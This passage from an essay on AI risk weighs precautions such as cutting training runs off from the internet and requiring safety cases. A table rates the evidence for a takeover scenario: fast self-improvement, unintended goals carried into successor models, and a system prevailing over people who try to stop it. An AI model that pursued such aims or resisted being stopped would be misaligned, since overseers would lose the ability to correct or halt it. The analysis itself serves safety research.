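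It is reasonable to give an untested step a lower probability, but not zero. Disconnecting a training run from the internet takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Halting all frontier research would be far more disruptive and needs a stronger case. Large stakes alone don't justify a halt, because Good also appealed to large stakes when he argued for building the machine.

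Developers could also take on more of the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that these documents are difficult to make as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

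The evidence for the three assumptions is uneven:

| Assumption | Tested? | What a fuller test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In part, through the time people took to notice and stop particular incidents | Rounds of self-improvement that finish before people can respond |
| Goal | In part: directly for unintended conduct, but not for aims passed on through rounds of self-improvement | An unintended aim that lasts beyond one task and survives in a model's successors |
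| Power | Not at all, although researchers have measured some of the abilities it would need | A system that prevails over people who are trying to stop it |
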